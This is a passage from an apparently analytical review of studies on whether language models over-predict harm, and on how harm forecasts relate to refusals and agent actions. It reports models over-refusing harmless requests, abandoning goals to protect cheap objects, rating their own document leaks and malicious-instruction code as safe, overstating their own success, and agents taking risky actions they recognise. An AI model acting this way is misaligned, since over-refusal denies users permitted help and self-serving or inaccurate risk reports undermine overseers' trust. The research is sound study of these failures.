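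The experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separates the two sources better. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, one originally used for each model. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which a number mentioned in the question pulls the answer towards it. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

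Fine-tuning still changed the models' scores, but the direction of the change depended on the base model. One test measured whether a conclusion's plausibility affects how a model judges its logic. The original fine-tuning moved T5's score on this test from about zero to +0.50 and OLMo's from about zero to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most models still shifted in the direction associated with their base model.

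This suggests that Qwen and Llama might have moved in opposite directions in the OptimismBench pairs because their base models differ, rather than because their developers trained them differently afterwards. Fine-tuning each model on the other's data would help settle this. Itzhak and colleagues varied instruction data in general and didn't measure harm forecasts, so their result doesn't show how much safety data matters.

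### Changing only the safety data

Researchers should start by training one base model twice, with and without safety examples. In the second run, they should replace the safety examples with the same number of examples of similar length that contain no refusals or warnings, because deleting them would also give the second model less training. They could also train versions with half the safety data. If safety data raises harm forecasts, the forecasts from these versions should usually fall between those of the first two models.

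The replacement has to cover every stage of training. A reward model trained on raters' safety judgements would bring those judgements back during reinforcement learning, even if the example answers contained none, so the researchers would need to train a separate reward model for the control version.

They would also need events that aren't harmful, because safety training might make a model say that everything is more likely. Let h be the average forecast for harmful events and n the average for neutral events that happen about equally often, with S for the model trained on safety data and C for the control. The effect on harm in particular is

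(h_S − h_C) − (n_S − n_C).

If training on safety data raises a model's forecasts from 12% to 18% for harmful events and from 12% to 17% for neutral ones, only 1 of the 6 percentage points is specific to harm.

Random variation between training runs is another problem. Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases nearly vanished with one seed and were strong with another. If a model's average forecast varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and each version has m runs, the standard error of the difference between versions is s√(2/m). With s = 4 points and three runs each, that is about 3.3 points, which is too large to detect a 3-point tilt. Sixteen runs each would reduce it to about 1.4 points. That would take a lot of compute for a large model but would be manageable for a small one. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show whether the effect depends on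 the base.

It would also help to train separate versions of a model on different kinds of safety data: one only on refusals, one only on helpful answers with added warnings, and one only on answers that state risks accurately. If training on refusals changed what a model agrees to do but not its forecasts, that would support the separation view. The inflation view would gain support if training on warnings raised the forecasts.

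Safety training may still influence the control model. Recent base models have probably been trained on many replies by safety-tuned assistants, because people post them online. An older base model, or one trained on text from before late 2022, would avoid most of this problem.

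## Do forecasts take account of who is acting?

Even a model that is unbiased overall will over-predict harm for experts if it gives them the same forecast as novices. Models change their forecasts when a scenario mentions someone's experience, but there is little evidence on whether they change them by the right amount, and none has been found so far for dangerous physical work. Some models refuse more often when users mention their own credentials. Models are usually too optimistic when they forecast how their own work will turn out.

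### People described in the scenario

Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of good or bad news to their invented scenarios and compared the forecasts. In a startup scenario, for example, the founder had either ten years of industry experience or no startup experience. The good news raised forecasts by 13 to 15 points on average, and the bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between the good-news and bad-news forecasts was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

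Only some of the added sentences concern skill. Others describe the startup's situation, such as having kept several customers or having expenses that are growing almost as fast as its revenue. The published gaps average over all of these sentences, so the effect of experience alone could be larger or smaller than those gaps.

A gap of 20 points would be too small for some jobs. If the two forecasts of success are about 40% and 60%, the odds of success are about 2.3 times higher with the good news than with the bad. In the climbing example, where the novice fails 20% of the time and the expert 2%, the odds differ by a factor of about 12. A model that applied the factor of 2.3 to the climb would take account of skill but still put the expert's risk at about 10%, nearly five times the actual figure. The same factor would be too large for a job where experience hardly matters. Without real outcomes,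 we can't tell from the scenarios which error the models make.

Cho and Koshiyama also wrote sets of four questions in which the evidence builds up step by step, so the forecast probability should keep moving in one direction. In English, the five models' forecasts moved the wrong way on 27.8% to 33.3% of the steps. Three of the models also answered in nine other languages, where the rate ranged from 26% to 47% and was highest for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese.

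A model that answered at random would get the direction wrong about half the time, so these forecasts follow the evidence, but only loosely. Some of the reversals may be noise, because a little random variation can swap the order of two forecasts that should be 60% and 62%. The sets test how forecasts respond to evidence in general, not to skill in particular. If models handle skill in the same way, they may rate a complete beginner's risk above a veteran's but still give a climber with five years' experience a higher risk than one with two.

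Nobody in these scenarios is in physical danger. No experiment found so far asks a model how likely an injury is when an expert does a dangerous physical task and when a novice does the same task. Researchers could adapt the text test in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which contains 319 situations. Human annotators judged that 281 of them could lead to a moderate or severe injury. The labels record how bad the injury could be and whether an instruction makes it more or less likely, but not how skilled the person is. Researchers could easily add "a qualified electrician" or "someone who has never done this" to each situation, but finding injury rates for both would be much harder.

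### Users who mention their credentials

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that language models refused legitimate cybersecurity requests more often when the request mentioned authorisation. The study used 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 21.8% of those that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the "blue team" of defenders, and 11.6% of the rest.

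Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive. Or models may have learned that attackers often pretend to be authorised, so they treat a claim of authorisation as a sign of a jailbreak (an attempt to talk the model out of its restrictions).

Students may instead have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something alarming. To check this, the researchers had a model remove the authorisation from the wording, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper describes rewording the refused requests. If the answered requests kept their original result, the rate could not rise. It would fall whenever a model happened to answer on the second try, even if the new wording made no difference.

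The samples are also small and the measurements rough. Judging by the published rates, only about 130 requests mentioned authorisation. The paper's highest refusal rate was 50%, for requests that mentioned authorisation and contained a word like "exploit" or "payload", but it seems to be based on about ten requests. The software that detected refusals searched for phrases such as "could be used for", so it probably counted some helpful answers with warnings as refusals. In a check on 200 replies, it labelled 50% as refusals, while human annotators labelled 35%.

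*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because it compares identical requests with and without a claim about the user's profession. The study tested four small open models on 1,000 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. The claims were "I am a defense lawyer" and a statement that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B all refused significantly more often with either claim. Qwen 3 8B's refusal rate hardly changed, and it refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without a claim.

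The researchers also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, a routine task for a court employee. On the English versions, Llama refused 18.8% of requests without the supreme court claim and 69.0% with it. Gemma refused almost no requests either way, so its reaction to the claim did not carry over to real documents.

Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite statement about the user's job than after an explicit instruction to ignore content restrictions. This is some evidence against the idea that models mistake credentials for a jailbreak, because the instruction is a much more obvious jailbreak. But the instruction may have worked on some prompts, which would lower its refusal rate. The study also did not test a version where the user claimed an unrelated job, such as baker, so the models may have reacted to the mention of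 courts and defence lawyers rather than to the claim of authority.

### A doctor asks for a meal plan

In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to false credentials when believing them could hurt someone. They wrote 11,712 prompts about food, most of which mention an eating disorder, and gave them to three small models. In some prompts, the user claims to be a doctor specialising in the disorder or says that such a doctor told them to ask.

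The published rates suggest that Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B reacted in opposite ways to a false claim to be a doctor. Qwen fully refused 5.9% of the prompts with the claim and 52.4% of the prompts with no false claim, and the paper concludes that the claim made it much more compliant. Gemma refused 97.3% with the claim and 83.9% without.

However, the two groups of prompts contain different kinds of request. The prompt counts imply that every doctor prompt asked for a food recommendation or a meal plan, while most prompts in the other group asked for permission to eat something, such as "Can I eat butter?". Across all users, Qwen fully refused about 59% of permission requests but only about 4% of requests for recommendations and meal plans. The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison, calculated from the paper's totals, with users who disclose an eating disorder and ask for recommendations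 or meal plans.

| Model | Refusals with a doctor claim | Refusals with no false claim, all requests | Refusals with no false claim, same requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.9% | 52.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.3% | 83.9% | 97–100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4% | 57.5% | 75–77% |

On the same requests, claiming to be a doctor made little difference to any of the models. Qwen nearly always helped and Gemma nearly always refused, with or without the claim. The user's gender made a bigger difference to Llama, which refused 67% of prompts when the user was a man and 47% of the same prompts when the user was nonbinary. So a model's responses may depend on who is asking without depending on anything relevant to the user's competence.

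Models can also ignore facts about a user that make a request more dangerous. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models a user's profile along with a request that would be harmless from most people. For example, a pregnant user might ask an agent to buy beer, or a convicted arsonist might ask how to start a fire quickly. On average, the models refused 18.6% of these requests, compared with 18.4% of requests from the same collection when the user was healthy and had no criminal record.

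The two sets differed in size and may have contained different mixes of requests, so the averages don't prove that the profiles had no effect. They clearly had some effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 63.8% of the dangerous requests and 30.5% of the harmless ones. When the researchers had it first write guidelines on what to avoid for that user, its refusals of the dangerous requests rose to 83.5%, and its refusals of the harmless ones fell. It seems to have had information about many of the risks without using it. These are older models, though, and the scoring counted only refusals as safe, so selling the beer with a warning about pregnancy counted as a failure.

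### When doubting the user makes sense

A model usually can't check what a user says about themselves, so it may be right to give a claim limited weight. Suppose that a share g of the people who say they are expert climbers are telling the truth, and that the rest are novices. With the failure rates from the climbing example, the correct forecast for someone who makes the claim is

2% × g + 20% × (1 − g).

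If 70% of the people who make the claim are telling the truth, the forecast comes to 7.4%. This is too high for each real expert, but it is calibrated across everyone who makes the claim. It is below the example's 10% action threshold, so the model should still support the climb. The model should advise against it only if fewer than about 56% of the claims are true.

A claim of authorisation can even be a reason for more suspicion. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people ask about an attack tool, and 900 of them are defenders. If 5% of the defenders mention their authorisation and half of the attackers falsely claim to have it, then 45 defenders and 50 attackers make the claim. More than half of those who claim authorisation are attackers, compared with about 6% of those who don't. A model facing such users would be right to refuse more often when users make the claim, even though this would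 be unfair to the 45 honest defenders.

Clinicians who worked with Pucci and colleagues gave a similar reason for caution. People with eating disorders may hide their symptoms or claim medical approval for a request to get advice that would harm them. Someone who falsely claims to be a tree surgeon has much less to gain, since they are the main person at risk.

A model that only doubts a user's claim of skill should still lower its forecast of harm when it has good reason to believe the person is competent, for example because the scenario states it as a fact or an employer has checked it. If the forecast stays the same even then, the model is ignoring skill. None of the studies of users' credentials asked for a forecast, so they can't show whether models doubt the claims or ignore skill.

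Authorisation also differs from skill. Skill makes a climber less likely to have an accident, but it can let an attacker do more damage. Even a model that estimated skill perfectly might therefore become more cautious when told that a user who could be an attacker has ten years of experience.

### Models forecasting their own success

Models have to judge their own competence when they decide whether to take on a task. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated its chances on coding tasks. Most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to tasks they could solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Claude models were the exception, improving on this measure and becoming less overconfident with each generation.

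In a second experiment, models received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. An accepted job earned $1 if the model succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, so accepting makes money on average when the chance of success is above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. After each accepted job, the model was told whether it had succeeded, and that result stayed in the conversation.

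At the end, all the models still predicted success more than half the time, although they had failed about half the jobs they took. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and made roughly no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth offer it was accepting only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. Its estimates already contained some useful information, and it began to benefit from them once it was willing to turn jobs down, even though it had not become better at picking out the tasks it could solve.

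The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated estimates, assuming some aversion to risk. This fits part of the separation view, because a model can forecast too optimistically and still decline a job out of caution. But caution didn't make up for the bad forecasts, and the models would have earned more with accurate estimates.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success at several points during the work and again after reviewing the finished code.

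| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate after review | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

After reviewing the code, Claude Opus 4.5 put the chance of failure at 39% when the real rate was 73%, which is 34 points too low. Earlier, three quarters of the way through, it had put the chance at 83%, 10 points too high. The same model can therefore under-predict or over-predict failure on the same tasks, depending on when it makes the forecast.

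The doubts that appeared during the work were not much use as a warning, because estimates of success fell about as much on tasks that eventually succeeded as on those that failed. Barkan and colleagues, however, found that Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked on an easier set of programming tasks. In that study the model doing the task gave the estimates itself, which may explain some of the difference.

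A model's first estimate sometimes contains no information about the task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model, before any training in forecasting, began all 64 simulated household tasks with a confidence of exactly 50%. In a larger test, it succeeded about 20% of the time. Its estimates later in a task looked more informative, but a formula that only counts steps can also seem to predict failure, because failed attempts tend to differ in length from successful ones.

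### Judging an action it has just taken

Kaddour and colleagues had models review their own code and each other's, and the models did not consistently rate their own higher. GPT-5.2 Codex gave its own code a chance of success 23 points higher than it gave code from another company's model, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code 19 points above its own. GPT's code passed more often, so some of these gaps may reflect a real difference in quality.

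*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) removed that problem by having a model rate the same action in two settings. In one, the model had just taken the action and the user asked how risky or correct it was. In the other, a user presented the action in a new conversation. All ten models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were compared this way, and they tended to rate an action more favourably when they had just taken it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 after leaking them itself. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

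In one coding test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project's files if they had written that code earlier in the conversation. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after being made to click it. This paper appears to be an earlier account of the same research as the coding test, so it doesn't count as independent support.

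Most of these ratings can't be checked against accident records or probabilities, but the coding ratings can be checked against test results. In a new conversation, GPT-5's ratings almost perfectly separated code that passed its tests from code that failed, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same reply and to 0.92 when it did so in the next reply. The ratings rose most for code that didn't work, so the more favourable view was a mistake rather than a better-informed judgement.

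The bias depended on the action appearing in the assistant's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had produced the action. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias doesn't seem to come from a belief that the model is more skilled than others. The model may still be playing a character who has just clicked the link, and such a character probably thinks the link is safe. This explanation fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues, but Khullar and colleagues did not test it.

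Researchers often measure how well a model spots danger with a fixed set of actions that people or other models produced. A model's bias in judging its own actions is weak or absent on these, so the model could do well on such a test and still miss the risks in what it has just done.

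## Do harm forecasts drive refusals and plans?

A mistaken harm forecast matters most when it leads a model to refuse a request, give timid advice or abandon a plan. In experiments, the link between judging danger and acting on it is often weak, unlike in the simplest account, where a model forecasts the probability of harm and compares it with a threshold to decide what to do. Models refuse harmless requests because of a few words, and agents take actions that the same model, when asked, calls dangerous. Hardly any of these experiments asked for a probability, so they are better evidence of how models use a judgement of danger than of whether that judgement is too high.

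### Refusals that follow the wording

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, CB-Bench, to measure consequence-blindness, the tendency to react to a request's wording rather than to the consequences of answering it. Each request consists of a background sentence that sounds either alarming or innocent, and a question whose answer is either dangerous or harmless. The benchmark has 150 groups of four requests, one for each combination, on subjects such as gene editing, lockpicking and anonymous payments. GPT-4o generated the requests, which the researchers filtered by hand, and also graded the models' replies.

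All twelve models in the study refused dangerous requests with innocent backgrounds more often than harmless requests with alarming ones. Even Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which refused 65% of the harmless requests, refused about 82% of the dangerous ones. A model that went only by wording would have shown the reverse pattern, so "blindness" is too strong a word. Consequences counted for more than wording in every model, but wording still led the models to refuse many harmless requests and answer some dangerous ones.

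Reasoning before answering didn't reliably reduce over-refusal. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons step by step refused 57% of the harmless requests, while the ordinary version refused 38%. Wu and colleagues conclude that training models to reason makes over-refusal worse. But the four lowest over-refusal rates in their results, all below 10%, also came from reasoning models. Those four answered about two thirds or more of the dangerous requests, so they may just refuse fewer requests of any kind.

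The models seem to have the information they need to make better decisions. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether a request was dangerous from a small Qwen model's internal activity, using only requests whose wording and consequences agreed, then tested it on requests where the two conflicted. The classifier separated dangerous requests from harmless ones almost perfectly when it used the model's middle layers, but did worse with the later layers, closer to the output. This supports the separation view, but a classifier that sorts requests into two groups can't show whether the model would put a particular risk at 2% or 20%.

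### Training on consequences

To make models act on this information, Wu and colleagues built CS-Chain-4k, a set of 4,000 requests with replies that reason through the consequences of helping. They had a larger Qwen model write five replies to each request and dropped requests that got no safe reply. They then fine-tuned two small chat models on the set. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the models on replies with general safety reasoning, and on the same replies with the reasoning removed.

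The table gives refusal rates on the two kinds of CB-Bench request where wording and consequences conflict. The last column is the difference between the two rates, which would be 100 points for a model whose refusals depended only on consequences.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Refused: dangerous, innocent wording | Refused: harmless, alarming wording | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 39.4% | 26.0% | 13 |
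| Qwen2.5-7B | Safe replies, no reasoning | 85.2% | 68.8% | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General safety reasoning | 80.5% | 55.0% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning about consequences | 83.3% | 53.2% | 30 |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 29.9% | 17.3% | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe replies, no reasoning | 91.3% | 74.2% | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | General safety reasoning | 75.4% | 52.9% | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | Reasoning about consequences | 80.0% | 51.3% | 29 |

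CS-Chain-4k, which the paper presents as a way to reduce over-refusal, does so on this benchmark only in comparison with the other safety training. Over-refusal doubled for Qwen and tripled for Mistral compared with the original models. The results were milder on XSTest, an older set of harmless requests with alarming words, where the share of requests Qwen answered rose from 65.6% to 70.6% after the training and Mistral's share fell from 70.7% to 67.9%.

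The training made refusals depend more on consequences, since the difference in the last column more than doubled for both models. Most of that gain came from including any kind of safety reasoning, and reasoning specifically about consequences added 5 or 6 points. All three kinds of training also made the models refuse more requests of both types, as a lower action threshold would. Nobody asked the models for probabilities before and after training, so we can't tell whether their harm forecasts also changed.

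### How often current assistants refuse harmless requests

Published over-refusal rates for recent assistants range from almost zero to about a third, and the choice of test seems to matter as much as the choice of model. *RefusalBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33% of its benign prompts. In the developer's test of benign requests on sensitive topics, the same model refused 0.23%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong. Because these figures are so far apart, neither is much use as a general over-refusal rate. Comparing models on the same test is safer. On *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 also refused 33% of the benign prompts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4% and Grok 4.20 refused 3%.

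Newer models show no single trend in over-refusal. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic reports that the model's over-refusal rate is among the lowest of any recent model. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

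Some refusals come from separate classifiers rather than the model's own judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 runs behind such classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses and can block them. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyber tasks, and that the classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses. They trigger on fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

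The effect on users can be large. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed roughly 8% of the tasks in one index of economically useful work, mostly science questions, to the older Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. A company that deliberately widens its safety margin lowers the threshold for blocking, and the model behind the classifier may still have a sensible estimate of the risk.

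### Advice against both options

In a small pilot, Cho and Koshiyama found mostly cautious recommendations, which seemed to show that models can forecast optimistically and still give cautious advice. The models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action, such as trying an ambitious recipe for dinner guests, and separately rated the alternative, such as sticking to simpler dishes. The six models that the paper describes as cautious had negative scores, from −13.2 for GLM-4.5-Air to −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B.

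However, this score has the same flaw as Skew, because it depends only on the sum of the two ratings. Llama's ratings added up to about 30, and GPT-5.4's to about 63. Llama therefore averaged 15 for each option, and since 0 means strongly recommending against an option, it was mostly advising against both the ambitious recipe and the simple one. The flaw also affects the pilot's ratings of opportunities and risks, where the positive scores mean only that the models tended to rate both as significant.

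The pilot therefore shows that models were reluctant to endorse either course, which could look like caution to a user who wanted a decision. It doesn't show that models prefer the cautious option, and it shouldn't count as evidence for the separation view.

### Giving up a goal to avoid harm

*ManagerBench* tests plans more directly by making the model choose between achieving a goal and avoiding harm. In one scenario, a model managing a farm can either meet its efficiency target and cause minor injuries among the workers, or protect the workers and miss the target. The main set has 1,428 scenarios with harm to people. In another 1,012, the option that meets the goal damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the benefit clearly outweighs the damage.

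Simhi and colleagues also asked the models which option was more harmful to people, on a scale from 1 (the option that meets the goal is much more harmful) to 7 (the other option is much more harmful), with 4 as neutral. The table combines these ratings with the models' choices.

| Model | Avoided harm to people | Gave up the goal to protect objects | Harm rating, people at risk | Harm rating, only objects at risk |
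|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.9% | 1.7% | 1.07 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 2.7% | 2.49 | 4.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 15.4% | 1.46 | 4.21 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 55.9% | 1.83 | 4.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 87.2% | 2.99 | 3.61 |
| Human raters | – | – | 2.14 | 4.00 |

Qwen-3-8B rated the harm to people as most severe but almost always accepted it, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it as mildest and almost always avoided it. If perceived harm drove these choices, Qwen-3-8B should have avoided the harm more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

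Sonnet's behaviour towards objects is the clearest case of excess caution. It was the only model that leaned towards seeing some harm to people in the object scenarios, but a difference of 0.39 points from neutral hardly explains why it gave up its goal in 87% of them. GPT-5 leaned slightly the other way and still gave up its goal in more than half. (Replies without a clear choice counted against a model in both sets, but most models gave a clear choice at least 95% of the time.)

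An inflated forecast is also an unlikely explanation because the scenarios state the share of people harmed (5% or 15%) and the operational gain (10% or 50%). A model has little left to forecast unless it rejects those figures. All the models avoided harm more often when the share rose to 15%, but GPT-5 and Sonnet hardly changed their choices when the gain rose from 10% to 50%. A model using the expected-value rule should accept more risk for a bigger gain, so these two don't seem to have followed it.

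Choices can also change when the facts about harm stay the same. With an added instruction to achieve the goal because nothing else mattered, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided harm to people in 0.7% of cases, down from 56.0%. Sonnet's rate dropped only to 89.6%, and it gave up the goal to protect objects slightly more often than without the instruction.

This evidence supports Simhi and colleagues' view that the problem is the models' priorities, not their perception of harm. But the ratings compare the harmfulness of two options and don't measure probabilities, so a model could match people's ratings and still overestimate how often farm workers get hurt. The scenarios are also invented and force a choice between two options, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

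### Recognising a risk and acting anyway

Agents can fail to act on what they know about danger even without a reward for ignoring it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 records in which simulated agents did something risky, such as deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether they were important. When given a short description of each case and asked whether the action was risky, every model answered correctly more than 98% of the time. When the models read the full record instead, they recognised the risk in 60% to 88% of cases. When put in the agent's position just before the risky step, the models acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

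These models date mostly from 2024, and the study's design exaggerates the gap between recognising risk and acting safely. Every record contained a risky action, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% on both recognition tests, and its extreme over-prediction of harm would have counted as knowledge. The researchers also chose situations where similar agents had already acted dangerously, so the rates of safe behaviour are probably lower than in ordinary work.

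Still, a judgement that had little influence on its own could change behaviour once it became part of the procedure. GPT-4o acted safely in 9% of cases by default and in 54% with safety guidelines in its prompt. The rate reached 72% when a separate copy of the model, given a short description of the situation, criticised each proposed action.

*AgentAbstain* includes the harmless cases that the older study lacked. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other the detail makes acting wrong, harmful or unjustified. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should hold back (79.0%) than when it should act (76.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.4% when it should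 hold back and 90.5% when it should act, and the two models got both versions right in the same share of pairs.

In some tasks the warning sign appeared only after work had begun, and in 74% of the failures on these tasks the agent had already seen it. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Agents also refused tasks that would change something, like sending an email, about as often as tasks that only asked for information (63% against 62%). If forecasts of harm guided these decisions, we might expect more caution about actions that are hard to undo. However, many of the warning signs concerned missing or conflicting information, so not every failure involved ignoring a danger.

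*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) suggests why recognizing an unsafe action doesn't always stop a model from choosing it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues showed three open-weight models an action that broke a stated rule, asked for a verdict of "allow" or "block", and separately measured which action the model preferred. Sometimes a model gave the right verdict and still preferred the forbidden action. The information about safety was still present during the choice, because a classifier trained on the model's internal activity during verdicts could also pick out unsafe actions then, with scores from 0.76 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance.

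Chen and colleagues then altered the internal activity to push the verdict towards "block". This worked well on the verdict, but at matched strength it shifted the preferred action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as an alteration aimed at the action itself. If harm forecasts are as weakly connected to action as these verdicts are, correcting an inflated forecast might do little to make an over-cautious agent less cautious. This remains a guess, because they tested compliance with rules, not predicted probabilities.

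### Guardrails that forecast before acting

A predictive guardrail is meant to supply the missing connection between harm forecasts and an agent's actions by forecasting the consequences of the agent's next action. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three arrangements. Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's private details.

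- **No prediction.** The agent relies on its own reasoning. It may notice the private details, or it may publish them.
- **Advisory prediction.** The agent can ask a second model what would happen. If that model warns about the private details, the agent may remove them or publish anyway.
- **Binding prediction.** The guardrail checks the action whether or not the agent asks. If the predicted risk is too high, it blocks publication and returns an explanation. The agent must then propose a new version, which goes through the same check.

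By default, the same model acted as both agent and predictor. On digital office tasks, the researchers scored safety and completion separately, each from 0 to 100. The safety score measured how well agents stayed within limits on tools, files and information. The table shows two of the four models.

| Arrangement | Qwen3.5-27B safety | Qwen3.5-27B completion | GLM-5.3-Flash safety | GLM-5.3-Flash completion |
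|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.4 | 85.7 |
| Advisory | 73.4 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 84.2 |
| Binding | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

The binding check made both models safer but lowered completion by about 1 point for Qwen and about 8 points for GLM. Advice made both slightly less safe. On simulated household tasks, a binding check raised the share of tasks Gemini 3.7 Flash completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0%, but lowered GLM's share from 28.3% to 21.2%.

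Checking every action uses many more tokens (the units of text that models process). On the digital tasks, the binding arrangement used about 850,000 tokens per task, 6.3 times as many as with no prediction. On household tasks, it used about three times as many.

Advice did so little partly because agents often didn't ask for it. They consulted the predictor at least once in 25% to 47% of digital tasks, depending on the model. After a consultation they usually changed their next action, but at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Advice could also be falsely reassuring. In one case, an agent asked about a compliance report it had already prepared, received a predicted risk of zero and filed the report, which broke a rule on access.

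The forecasts missed many risks, especially further ahead. Zhao and colleagues tested predictors on the current action and later ones, up to the sixth action in the digital tasks and the third in the household tasks. For several models, the share of risky actions they caught dropped sharply after the first action, even when overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy can hide this drop because most actions are safe. If 10% of actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 90% accurate but catches none of the risky ones. On these tasks, missed risks were a more obvious problem than exaggerated ones.

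When the researchers tampered with the binding check's forecasts by replacing Qwen's explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score surprisingly rose to 88.6, while completion dropped to 71.9. They take this as evidence that agents don't make proper use of what the forecasts contain. But the tampering didn't change the verdict of "risky" or "safe", which controls the block. Three of the other four kinds of tampering also left the verdict unchanged. A more modest reading is that the block made the agent safer, while the explanation helped it find an acceptable way to finish the job.

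The remaining kind of tampering reversed the verdict, so that the check blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. Qwen then scored 90.1 for safety and 13.7 for completion, and Gemini scored 100 and 4.7. These agents looked safe largely because they completed so few tasks. This reversal is the closest the study comes to testing a guardrail that constantly raises false alarms.

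The researchers also replaced the forecasts with the real result of trying each action in a separate copy of the environment. This made only one of the three models safer. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with its own forecasts to 82.4, and its completion improved slightly. The safety scores of Qwen (84.7) and GLM (73.8) barely changed.

A plan can even influence the harm forecast. In one household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, partly because pouring was the task's goal. The strip was still live, and the agent failed the safety check.

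### What an inflated forecast would do

None of these experiments fed an agent forecasts that were too high by a known amount, but the effect is easy to work out for a simple binding check. Suppose that the check blocks any action with a forecast risk of at least t, and that inflation multiplies the odds of harm by M. The check then blocks an action when its real risk q satisfies

q ≥ t/(t + M(1 − t)).

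With accurate forecasts, M is 1 and the check starts blocking when the real risk reaches t, as intended. The table applies M = 9 to the climbing example, in which only the expert should climb. The inflated forecasts are about 16% for the expert and 69% for the novice.

| Blocking threshold | Real risk at which the check blocks | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | Allowed | Allowed, wrongly |
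| 50% | 10% | Allowed | Blocked |
| 10% | 1.2% | Blocked, wrongly | Blocked |

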